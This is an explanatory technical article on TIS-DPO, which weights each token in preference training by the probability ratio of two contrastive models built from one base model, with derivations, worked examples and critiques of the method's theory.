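# Building contrastive language models from one base model to estimate token weights for preference training

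## Why preference training needs a weight for each token

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to people's judgements of its answers. The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which annotators preferred (the winning response) to the other (the losing response). The usual methods apply that judgement to the whole text, so every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the winning response counts as good and every token in the losing one as bad. Some research instead gives each token its own weight. One way to obtain the weights is to derive two models from the same base model, one favouring winning responses and the other favouring losing ones, and compare where their predictions differ. These differences may not fall on the words the annotators cared about, because winning and losing responses can also differ in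 length, in style and in who or what wrote them.

### A preference pair

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) includes a preference pair whose prompt asks how to use hacked customer data for marketing without getting caught. The winning response calls the use of stolen information unethical and advises the company to ask its customers for permission. The losing response suggests pseudonyms for the customers, encryption, firewalls and an outside security provider. The pair comes from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset of 166,800 preference records built from the answers of Llama-family models. Some records have separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and others have a single judgement that trades the two off.

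Encryption and firewalls are sound advice for anyone who keeps customer data. The losing response is bad because of the purpose the advice serves, and a single label on the whole response cannot separate the two.

### From next-token probabilities to the DPO loss

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

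$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y^{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Supervised fine-tuning works directly on this sum. The developer supplies example responses, and training raises the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update and contrasts it with preference training, which tunes the model at the level of whole responses. Preference training also includes examples of what to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning lacks.

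Learning from comparisons requires a rule that links them to scores, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a number $r$, the reward, and sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance.

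Before 2023 the standard procedure was to fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from the known solution of the reinforcement-learning problem and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log Z(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

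The model in training is $\pi_\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds $\pi_\theta$ to it. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the losing response's reward from the winning one's. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities. Liu and colleagues write this loss out token by token. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model in training gives to token $t$ of a response, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and let $q_t$ be the reference model's probability for the same token. The loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is then

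$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t \in y_w} \log \frac{p_t}{q_t} - \beta \sum_{t \in y_l} \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}\right)\right]$$

where the first sum runs over the tokens of the winning response, the second over those of the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. This is the 2023 loss with the products expanded, and nothing in it distinguishes one token of a response from another.

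### What equal treatment does

In an invented preference pair, the prompt is "Who wrote *Frankenstein*, and when did it come out?" One response is "Mary Shelley wrote it, and it came out in 1828." The other is "Percy Shelley wrote it, and it came out in 1818." An annotator who cares most about the author prefers the first response, although its date is wrong and the other response's date is right.

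The derivative of the DPO loss shows that each training step moves the model towards every token of the winning response and away from every token of the losing one, and scales all these moves by the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward that the current model implies. The factor is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both implied rewards are zero, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is 0.05. "Mary" and "1828" in the winning response each get a push of +0.05, while "Percy" and "1818" in the losing response each get −0.05. The step therefore reinforces a false date and suppresses a true one, although the preference judgement was about the author.

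Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference also titled *TIS-DPO*, described this as treating tokens "with the same gradient". Strictly, the tokens share a factor, but their gradients differ. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a token's gradient, measured at the model's output scores, as $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the token. A model that has learned the relevant facts might give "Shelley" after "Mary" a probability of 0.98 and the false year 0.02. The gradients then have sizes 0.04 and 1.96, so the gradient for the false year is about fifty times as large. By the same formula, the penalty on "1818" is small if the model already gave that date a high probability, and the suppression of true statements should do the most harm where the model is less certain of them.

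Tokens that the loss "reinforces" can also become less probable, because the loss rewards a wider gap between the two responses, and the gap can widen while both probabilities fall. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is expected. If the reference model comes from fine-tuning on winning responses, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over such responses starts at zero and can only go down as the models diverge. So the false year in the example may well end up less probable than it began, even though the loss gives it the same upward push as the author's name.

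One objection is that these errors should cancel over thousands of pairs, because true dates presumably appear more often in winning responses than in losing ones. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives this objection some support. They rederived DPO token by token and proved that the method can represent any per-token reward, up to shifts that leave the preferences unchanged. They then trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and scored single tokens by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The researchers planted two false details in a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The scores changed at the two false details and hardly moved elsewhere. In this case, a model trained only on whole-response labels had learned which words were wrong.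 However, the evidence is a handful of examples judged by eye, and the researchers asked for a larger study.

Liu and colleagues accept that DPO does some of this sorting by itself. Their complaint is that the training signal remains noisy, and they back it with a theorem. Suppose each token has its own reward, and let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the average token rewards of a winning response with $n_w$ tokens and a losing one with $n_l$. Call the expected difference between the two averages $\Delta$. The theorem puts a limit on how often the order comes out wrong:

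$$P(S_w \le S_l) \le e^{-2\Delta^2/V}, \qquad V = \sum_{i} \left(\frac{c_i}{n_w}\right)^2 + \sum_{j} \left(\frac{c_j}{n_l}\right)^2$$

The first sum in $V$ covers the winning tokens and the second the losing ones, and each $c$ is the range within which a token's reward can vary. The left side of the inequality is the chance that a pair is noise, meaning that the winner is worse on average than the loser. Wider ranges raise the limit on the right. A higher limit allows more noise but doesn't prove there is any. The proof also uses McDiarmid's inequality, which assumes independent quantities, and the tokens in a sentence are hardly independent. A larger gap between the average rewards lowers the limit, as the paper's appendix states, but the main text and the slides state the opposite.

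An experiment by Dutulescu and colleagues gives better evidence that treating all tokens equally does harm. They left the winning tokens alone and reduced the penalty on losing tokens whose gradients pointed the same way as the winning response's. At ordinary settings the harm from equal treatment was modest, as their model scored 0.97 points above plain DPO on average across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The advantage grew when they lowered $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference, and plain DPO deteriorated sharply.

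### Why the weights are missing from the data

Annotators compare whole responses. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that such a judgement does not show which parts of a text influenced it. Nobody recorded that "Mary" determined the preference and "1828" did not, so Liu and colleagues have no true token weights to check their estimates against.

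Asking annotators for more detailed labels may be less expensive than is commonly assumed. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (2024) calls human labelling of tokens expensive and time-consuming, but measurements of similar tasks suggest the added expense is modest. Wu and colleagues paid workers to mark faulty spans in one answer per question, and separately to rank four answers to the same question. Either task took about six minutes and cost $1.65. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators needed 455 seconds to mark what they liked and disliked in two long responses, give reasons and pick a winner, against 419 seconds to pick a winner alone, which suggests that most of the time goes into reading.

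Existing datasets would need another round of annotation. At 455 seconds a pair, marking up as many pairs as PKU-SafeRLHF has preference records would take about 21,000 hours. Annotators also tend to mark different spans. CH-Wang and colleagues had four annotators mark the same 100 items and found negligible agreement on the exact spans, though they argue that people who mark different things need not disagree. In Wu and colleagues' study, exact boundaries also matched poorly, but agreement was reasonably high on whether a given sentence or part of a sentence contained an error. People can apparently label clauses, but no one has yet got them to supply a separate number for each token.

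A strong language model can do the marking instead. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* used LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters to rate the words of search queries, then converted the word ratings to token ratings, because different models split words into tokens differently. *Text2Grad* (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique of each response and label spans as positive, neutral or negative to match the critique. This costs far less than human work, though it still requires running a large model over every response. The more serious drawback is that the labels reflect the large model's judgment. If the annotators of the original pairs used other criteria, the labels will miss them.

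### Two models in place of the missing labels

*2D-DPO* (2024) sorts the sources of fine-grained signals into human annotation, annotation by a stronger model, and information already inside the model. The per-token score from the Reddit experiment is of the last kind, because it measures the difference at each token between a model that has learned from preferences and a reference model that has not. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues kept this comparison but replaced the reference model with one that leans the opposite way. Of these two "contrastive models", $\pi^+$ leans towards winning responses and $\pi^-$ towards losing ones. Their method, TIS-DPO, takes the token log-ratio, $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, for a token given the same preceding text and turns it into a positive weight that multiplies the token's term in the loss.

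In the *Frankenstein* pair, the log-ratio would ideally be high at "Mary" and near zero or negative at "1828", since wrong dates should be no more common in winning responses than in losing ones. But if the winning responses in a dataset contained more dates than the losing ones, true or false, $\pi^+$ would assign higher probability to dates and "1828" would get a high weight.

Other researchers have since found other signals. *TD-DPO* (2026) lists TIS-DPO with three other methods that weight tokens, and separately names methods that train only on a few key tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues note that TIS-DPO, unlike their own approach, requires building two contrastive models first.

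Liu and colleagues tried three ways to build the contrastive models $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. The prompt-based method uses the original model twice, once with an instruction to be, say, harmless and once with an instruction to be harmful. The SFT-based method uses supervised fine-tuning to train $\pi^+$ on the winning responses and $\pi^-$ on the losing ones. The DPO-based method trains $\pi^+$ with ordinary DPO and $\pi^-$ with reversed DPO, which swaps the winning and losing labels.

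## Turning two models' probabilities into a token weight

The contrastive models supply two probabilities for every token in the dataset, and the loss needs one positive number. Liu and colleagues run both models over each response, take the token log-ratio at every position, cut off the extreme values and exponentiate the result:

$$w_t = k \cdot \exp\left(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\left(\log \frac{\pi^+_t}{\pi^-_t},\; L,\; U\right)\right)$$

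Here $\pi^+_t$ and $\pi^-_t$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The clamp raises any log-ratio below $L$ to $L$ and lowers any above $U$ to $U$. The constant $\mu$ sets how steeply and in which direction the weight changes with the log-ratio, and $k$ scales all the weights equally. The conference poster by Liu and colleagues gives $k = 1$, $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$, with $\mu = 1$ for winning responses and $\mu = -1$ for losing ones.

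The sign of $\mu$ changes because training raises the probability of tokens in winning responses and lowers it for tokens in losing responses. A token that $\pi^+$ favours should therefore get a large weight in a winning response and a small weight in a losing one, where training would make a good token less likely.

With these settings, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so between the bounds the weight is $\pi^+/\pi^-$ in a winning response and $\pi^-/\pi^+$ in a losing one.

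### Four tokens and the range of weights

The table below gives invented probabilities for four words that could appear in answers to the question about hacked customer data. Each word has one weight when it appears in a winning response and another when it appears in a losing one.

| Token | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | Log-ratio | After the clamp | Weight in a winning response | Weight in a losing response |
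|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unethical" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| "the" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "pseudonyms" | 0.02 | 0.20 | −2.30 | −0.50 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| "permission" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 1.50 | 4.48 | 0.22 |

"Unethical" is three times as probable under $\pi^+$, so its weight is 3 in a winning response and 1/3 in a losing one. "The" has a weight of 1, as every token does under DPO. The clamp limits the weights of the other two words. Without it, "permission" would have a weight of 18 in a winning response, and "pseudonyms" a weight of 10 in a losing one.

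The bounds keep the weight between $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ and $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ in a winning response. In a losing response, the sign of $\mu$ reverses the bounds, so the weight lies between $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$.

These ranges are lopsided. A token in a losing response reaches its maximum weight once it is 1.65 times as probable under $\pi^-$ as under $\pi^+$, so a word at that ratio gets the same weight as "pseudonyms", which is ten times as probable. For tokens that are more probable under $\pi^+$, the weights keep rising until the ratio reaches 4.48. The settings also tilt the loss towards the winning response. If every token in a pair had its maximum weight, each winning token would count 2.7 times as much as each losing token, whereas DPO weights them equally.

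TIS-DPO's weights depend on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, not their difference, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe them as coming from the "probability gap". A rare word with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 gets the same weight as "unethical", even though the difference is a hundred times smaller. Weights for rare words are therefore less reliable, since a small error in either model's estimate can change the ratio a lot. Liu and colleagues introduced the clamp to limit such swings, and they note that importance sampling, from which they derive the weight, tends to raise variance.

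Capping a token's weight is milder than discarding the token. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a similar choice when they use a ratio to correct for differences between a response's probabilities during training and those when it was generated. *Masked* importance sampling, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, sets the gradient to zero for any response whose ratio exceeds a threshold. *Truncated* importance sampling caps the ratio instead, and *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) notes that the response still contributes a gradient if one treats the capped weight as a constant. TIS-DPO also treats its weights as constants, computing them before training, so "Permission" still takes part in training, at a weight of 4.48. (TIS stands for token-level importance sampling in TIS-DPO, but for truncated importance sampling in the literature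 on truncation.)

Other designs never raise a token's weight above its value under DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues, who reweight only the losing tokens, keep every weight between 0 and 1. Their formula passes a score between −1 and 1 through the logistic function, so the weights actually fall between 0.27 and 0.73. TIS-DPO can raise a token's weight as well as lower it, so a correct log-ratio could help more, but an error could also do more harm.

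### What the log-ratio measures

Liu and colleagues treat the token log-ratio as an estimate of the token's reward. Bayes' rule gives a more literal reading. Suppose a coin toss decides whether $\pi^+$ or $\pi^-$ writes a response, and an observer who knows both models tries to tell from the text which one it was. Let $O_{t-1}$ be the odds in favour of $\pi^+$ after the first $t-1$ tokens. When token $t$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives

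$$P(\pi^+ \mid x, y^{\le t}) = \frac{P(\pi^+ \mid x, y^{<t})\; \pi^+(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}{P(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}$$

and the same expression with $\pi^-$ in place of $\pi^+$. Dividing one by the other removes the shared denominator and leaves the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token:

$$O_t = O_{t-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^+_t}{\pi^-_t}$$

Each token multiplies the odds by its probability ratio, which means that it adds its log-ratio to the log-odds. The coin toss makes the odds even at the start, so after a text of $T$ tokens

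$$\log O_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^+_t}{\pi^-_t}$$

If the four words in the table made up a whole text, the odds would be $3 \times 1 \times 0.1 \times 18 = 5.4$ to 1, and the observer would put the probability that $\pi^+$ wrote it at 84%. "Permission" changed the odds the most, and "the" did not change them at all.

A token's log-ratio is therefore the amount by which it shifts the log-odds between the two models as the source of the text. It reflects what annotators valued only to the extent that the models differ in that respect and no other. "Permission" may score highly because $\pi^+$ has learned that companies should ask for consent, but it would score just as highly if the winning responses came from a politer writer who used the word all the time.

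Differences in length can also affect the weights. If winning responses are longer than losing ones, a $\pi^+$ that imitates them will give the token that ends a response a low probability early on. If $\pi^+$ gives that token a probability of 0.02 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.20, the final token of a short winning response drops to a weight of 0.61, whether or not the response was too short. The other differences between the two models depend on which of the three routes produced them.

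The reading also explains where the large weights should fall. Both models are given the same preceding text, so only a token that was hard to predict from the prompt and earlier words can shift the odds by much. In the *Frankenstein* example from the previous section, "Percy" could have a strongly negative log-ratio, but "Shelley" after "Percy" would have one near zero, because both models would give it a high probability. A person highlighting the mistake would more likely mark the whole clause. A mistake that follows inevitably from an earlier one would get an ordinary weight, even if it was the one that annoyed the annotator.

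### Where the weight enters the loss

TIS-DPO builds on TDPO, a 2024 method by Zeng and colleagues that rewrites the preference loss token by token and adds a correction for how far the model has drifted from the reference. With $p_t$ and $q_t$ again standing for the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to token $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIS-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t \in y_w} w_t\left(\log \frac{p_t}{q_t} - D_t\right) - \beta \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t\left(\log \frac{p_t}{q_t} - D_t\right)\right)\right]$$

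The term $D_t$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models at position $t$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the average of $\log(p/q)$ over all the tokens that the model in training might write there. Each bracket compares the rise in the actual token's log-probability with this average rise. Setting every weight to 1 gives TDPO, and dropping $D_t$ as well gives DPO.

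At the first training step the model equals its reference, so $D_t$ is at its minimum of zero and contributes no gradient. The gradient on each token's log-probability is then the token's weight times $\beta/2$, written here as positive when it raises the probability and negative when it lowers it. With $\beta = 0.1$, "unethical" gets +0.15 in a winning response, "the" gets +0.05 (the same as under DPO), "pseudonyms" +0.03 and "permission" +0.22. In a losing response, "unethical" gets −0.017, "the" −0.05, "pseudonyms" −0.082 and "permission" −0.011.

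The weights are never negative, so they can weaken a push in the wrong direction but can't reverse it. The false date "1828" in the winning *Frankenstein* response would still get an upward push of at least +0.03. The true date "1818" in the losing response would still get a downward push, though that push could shrink to −0.011.

### Why the weight is exponential

Importance sampling estimates an average over one population from a sample of another. If a town is half women and half men, but a survey reached 80% women, the analyst multiplies each woman's answer by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each man's by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The weighted average then has the right expected value for the town. In general, for a target distribution $p$ and a sampling distribution $q$,

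$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[f \cdot \frac{p}{q}\right]$$

Liu and colleagues treat the real preference data, $D$, as the sample and an ideal dataset, $D^*$, as the target. In $D^*$, the next token has the same expected reward, $R^*$, whatever came before it. They consider such data ideal because they argue, from their theorem on noise, that treating its tokens equally would do no harm.

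Usually many distributions have a given expected reward, so the definition alone doesn't determine $D^*$. In their slides, Liu and colleagues add that the ideal distribution should be as close as possible to the real one. This is a standard problem in constrained optimisation. With KL divergence as the measure of closeness, one minimises

$$\sum_{y} D^*(y) \log \frac{D^*(y)}{D(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{y} D^*(y) = 1, \quad \sum_{y} D^*(y)\, r(y) = R^*$$

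where $y$ runs over the possible next tokens and $r(y)$ is the reward of each. Introducing a multiplier for each constraint and setting the derivative to zero makes $\log(D^*/D)$ a constant minus $\mu r$. Taking exponentials gives the second theorem of the TIS-DPO paper:

$$D^*(y) = \frac{D(y)}{w(y)}, \qquad w(y) = k\, e^{\mu r(y)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the multiplier that enforces the expected reward, and $k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so $k$ must be the average of $e^{-\mu r}$ over the real data (the paper's appendix gives the reciprocal). Both constants depend on the preceding text. Replacing the unknown reward $r$ with the clamped log-ratio turns $w$ into the formula used in training.

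The weights are exponential because the reweighted data must stay close to the original data, and the same requirement produces exponentials of other quantities. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, wanted weights that protect training from wrongly labelled pairs. They also penalised KL divergence from the original data and required the weights to average 1. Their solution is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\, \eta\, g)$, where $\eta$ is the chance that the label is wrong, $g$ is the size of the token-level gradient and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how sharply the weights fall. At $\lambda = 0$ all weights are equal, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches outright removal of risky tokens. Since $\eta$ is unknown and the full gradients take a lot of computation, they replace both with a comparison of how the tokens' probabilities rank within a batch. (They also wrongly state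 that TIS-DPO relies on external reward models.) The closeness requirement does not determine what belongs in the exponent, so TIS-DPO depends on the log-ratio being a good stand-in for the reward.

### A test with two tokens

A small example shows what the ideal dataset looks like. At some point in a response only two tokens can come next, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. In the real winning responses the good token appears 60% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.6. With $\mu = 1$, the good token has $w = k e$ and the bad one $w = k$. Dividing by these weights gives

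$$D^*(\text{good}) = \frac{0.6/e}{0.6/e + 0.4} \approx 0.36$$

The expected reward in the ideal winning data is therefore 0.36, well below the 0.6 of the real data. The expected reward falls whenever $\mu$ is above 0, unless all tokens have the same reward, because dividing by a weight that rises with the reward makes high-reward tokens rarer.

In losing responses $\mu$ is −1, which has the opposite effect. If the good token appears 40% of the time in the real losing responses, it appears 64% of the time in the ideal ones. Liu and colleagues require only that $R^*$ be higher for winning responses than for losing ones, but here the expected reward is 0.36 for the ideal winners and 0.64 for the ideal losers. In this two-token setting, the ideal winners have the higher expected reward only if the odds of the good token in real winning responses are more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its odds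 in real losing ones. Shares of 80% and 20% would meet this condition, but the 60% and 40% in this example do not.

Training is more sensible than this, because the loss *multiplies* by $w$ where importance sampling divides by it. In the example's winning responses, the good token gets a weight of 2.72 and the bad one a weight of 1, so the good token's share of the total weight rises from 60% to 80%. In losing responses, the bad token's share rises by the same amount. The weights concentrate training on the tokens that best fit their label, which is desirable, but the ideal dataset would require the opposite weighting.

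The change from dividing to multiplying happens in the middle of the derivation. Liu and colleagues start from an objective of the kind used in reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for tokens with a high advantage, meaning tokens better than its average choice at that point, and charges it for moving away from the reference. Since the tokens come from $D$ and the target is $D^*$, the correct factor on the advantage is $D^*/D = 1/w$. The best model for this objective then has the form

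$$\pi^*(y^t \mid x, y^{<t}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}{Z} \exp\left(\frac{Q}{w_t\, \beta}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the expected total reward from choosing the token and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in the derivation of DPO, the next step is to solve for the reward:

$$Q = w_t\, \beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + w_t\, \beta \log Z$$

The weight has moved from the denominator to the numerator, and it carries over into the loss. The algebra is sound, but the weight has opposite effects in the formula for $\pi^*$ and in training. In the formula, it multiplies $\beta$, which keeps the model close to its reference. For a given $Q$, a token with a weight of 3 therefore gets a third of the boost that a token with a weight of 1 gets, but in training it gets three times the push. The preference label only ranks two whole responses and doesn't set a separate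 $Q$ for each token, so gradient descent can satisfy the label without approaching the solution from which the loss was derived.

### What remains of the claim that training is unbiased

Liu and colleagues state that weighting makes the optimisation unbiased with respect to the ideal data. For the objective with $1/w$, this is true by definition if $w$ is exactly $D/D^*$ and the tokens come from $D$. After several later steps, it no longer follows.

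One difficulty is that a token's weight depends on the token itself, while the derivation treats it as independent of it. The quantity $Z$ sums over every token that could come next, and each has its own weight, yet the formula uses a single $w_t$ throughout. This matters when $Q$ becomes an advantage, which requires subtracting the average of $Q$ over the possible tokens. With one shared weight the two $\log Z$ terms cancel. If each token keeps its own weight, a remainder survives:

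$$\beta\,(w_t - \bar w) \log Z$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight over the tokens that the model might write. In the two-token example the weights are 2.72 and 1, so the remainder vanishes only in the special case $\log Z = 0$. The loss leaves it out.

Other token-weighted versions of DPO handle this term differently. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) weights the token terms but gives each response a single, unweighted $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels as it does in DPO. The derivation in *TGDPO* (2025) leaves partition functions (quantities like $Z$) in the preference model, then uses a theorem to remove them, on the ground that they don't depend on the model being trained.

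The derivation also changes the source of the tokens. The weighted objective includes the factor $D^*/D$ because its tokens come from the dataset. But when the appendix solves for the best model, the next token comes from the model being trained, so the factor no longer corrects anything.

Another problem is that the theorem corrects only the newest token and takes the preceding text as it stands in the real data. In a dataset of ideal responses, the earlier tokens would also have come from the ideal distribution, so the correction for a passage would be the product of the corrections at each position. If three tokens in a row each have a weight of 3, the full correction is $1/27$ rather than $1/3$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the general trade-off: separate corrections for each token are biased but have lower variance than one correction for the whole sequence.

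The practical method also departs from the corrected theory. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that $k$ and $\mu$ depend on the context, but they hold both constant. In the two-token example, $k$ should be 0.62 rather than 1. The ideal dataset was meant to equalise the rewards, and a constant $\mu$ fails to do this. Where the good token appears 90% of the time, $\mu = 1$ lowers the expected reward to 0.77, compared with 0.36 where it appears 60% of the time. The clamp improves stability but adds some bias, and the reward is itself an estimate.

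The claim of unbiasedness therefore applies to an intermediate objective that nobody optimises, not to the loss. It is safer to treat $w_t$ as a rule for distributing emphasis and judge it by its results. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) takes a similar view of a related technique. In one common form of reinforcement learning for language models, all the tokens of a response share one advantage, and an importance ratio multiplies each token's update. The paper argues that these ratios act mainly as update weights. In responses with a positive advantage, they give too much weight to tokens that are already probable, so the paper uses the reciprocal of the ratio there. As in TIS-DPO, the theory of importance sampling didn't settle whether to multiply or divide, and the choice depended on which tokens should get the largest updates.

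### Changing the settings

Liu and colleagues found that their results changed little when $k$ or the size of $\mu$ varied between 0.5 and 2. Every weight has $k$ as a factor and multiplies $\beta$, so setting $k$ to 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ is the same as leaving $k$ at 1 and setting $\beta$ to 0.2. The test of $k$ therefore shows only that the method tolerates values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, and does not measure the quality of the weights.

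The result for $\mu$ is more informative, because $\mu$ changes the weights relative to one another. At $\mu = 0.5$ the weights in a winning response run from 0.78 to 2.12, so the largest is 2.7 times the smallest. At $\mu = 2$ they run from 0.37 to 20, and the largest is 55 times the smallest. If such different weights lead to similar models, the exact exponential can't matter much, and a rougher rule that ranked the tokens in the same order might do about as well.

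Much wider bounds, $L = -4$ and $U = 8$, lowered the share of responses that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged safe from 96.7% to 91.8%. Plain DPO scored 74.4% on the same measure, so the wider bounds removed about a fifth of the improvement over DPO. At these bounds, a token in a winning response can have a weight of $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, so one token with an extreme ratio could outweigh all the others in a long answer.

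## Prompting the original model in opposite directions

The cheapest way to obtain the two sets of probabilities is to leave the model unchanged and vary the instructions it reads. The developer writes a positive system prompt $p^+$ and a negative one $p^-$. (A system prompt is text that comes before the user's message and sets how the model should behave.) The contrastive models are then the original model $\pi$ under each prompt:

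$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x, p^+), \qquad \pi^-(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x, p^-)$$

### One response under two prompts

The developer puts $p^+$ and the user's prompt in front of a response from the dataset and runs the model once over the whole text, without generating anything new. This pass gives the log-probability of every token in the response. A second pass uses $p^-$ instead, and subtracting its log-probabilities from those of the first pass gives the token log-ratios. The clamp and the exponential then turn these into weights. Winning and losing responses go through the same two prompts.

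Liu and colleagues wrote one pair of prompts for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. The harmless prompt describes the model as a harmless assistant and includes the sentence "You will refuse any responses that could potentially pose a security risk." The harmful prompt describes a harmful assistant that "will give harmful responses for any question". The helpfulness pair describes a helpful assistant that should give helpful responses for any question and an unhelpful assistant that should not. For the question about hacked customer data, the method works if "unethical" is more probable under the harmless prompt and "pseudonyms" is more probable under the harmful one.

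### From whole responses to single tokens

TIS-DPO took the idea from two methods that create or score whole responses without annotators. In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) aimed to improve on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model answers the same prompt twice and a language model judges which answer is better. The two answers are often so alike that the judgement is mostly noise. In RLCD, the model answers once under a positive prompt and once under a negative one, and the answer to the positive prompt is automatically labelled as better. The pairs are then used to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

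Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce answers with the desired quality. The two prompts should otherwise have wording as similar as possible, so that the answers don't differ in unrelated ways. Their prompts for harmlessness and helpfulness differ only in a short description in parentheses just before the assistant's answer. They found that in practice the second rule often deserves more attention than the first.

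Labelling by prompt fails when the negative prompt happens to produce the better answer. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), all eight of whom later worked on TIS-DPO, give an example in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. When asked how to make someone cry, the model suggested telling them that you never loved them when given the positive prompt, but suggested cutting onions when given the negative one.

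Their method, direct large model alignment (DLMA), therefore scores each generated pair by running both answers under both prompts. If $s_t$ is the token log-ratio, the score is

$$R = \sum_{t \in y_1} s_t - \sum_{t \in y_2} s_t$$

where $y_1$ is the answer written under the positive prompt and $y_2$ the one written under the negative prompt. The onions pair scored −6.0. In another pair, the user wanted to embarrass someone in return for an embarrassment. The positive prompt produced advice to see a counsellor and the negative prompt produced ideas for public ridicule, and the pair scored 50.2.

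DLMA then trains the model with a version of DPO that clamps $R$ to between −40 and 40 and subtracts $0.2R$ from the reward gap inside the logistic function. A pair with $R = 30$ needs a gap of 6 to reach the loss that a pair with $R = 0$ starts with. The onions pair keeps its label, so training still favours the crueller answer, but the pair's initial gradient is less than half as large as it would be without the score. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained with the scores won 30% of the time against one trained without them and lost 17%.

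Liu and colleagues justify the score with a hypothesis about single tokens. In their example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the answer begins "That is". The word "not" would make the answer safer, so it should be more probable under the positive prompt, while "good" would make the answer more dangerous and should be more probable under the negative prompt.

To turn this into a formula, let $V_t$ be the reward of the answer's first $t$ tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer is better with token $t$ than without it with probability $\sigma(V_t - V_{t-1})$. A second Bradley-Terry comparison, this time between the two prompts, gives the positive prompt a probability of $\pi^+/(\pi^+ + \pi^-)$ of winning the token, which equals $\sigma(s_t)$. The hypothesis is that for any quality there are prompts that make the two probabilities equal, so that

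$$s_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

The log-ratios over an answer of $T$ tokens then add up to $V_T - V_0$. Both answers have the same $V_0$, the reward of an empty answer to the question, so subtracting one answer's total from the other's cancels it, and $R$ is the difference in reward between the two answers.

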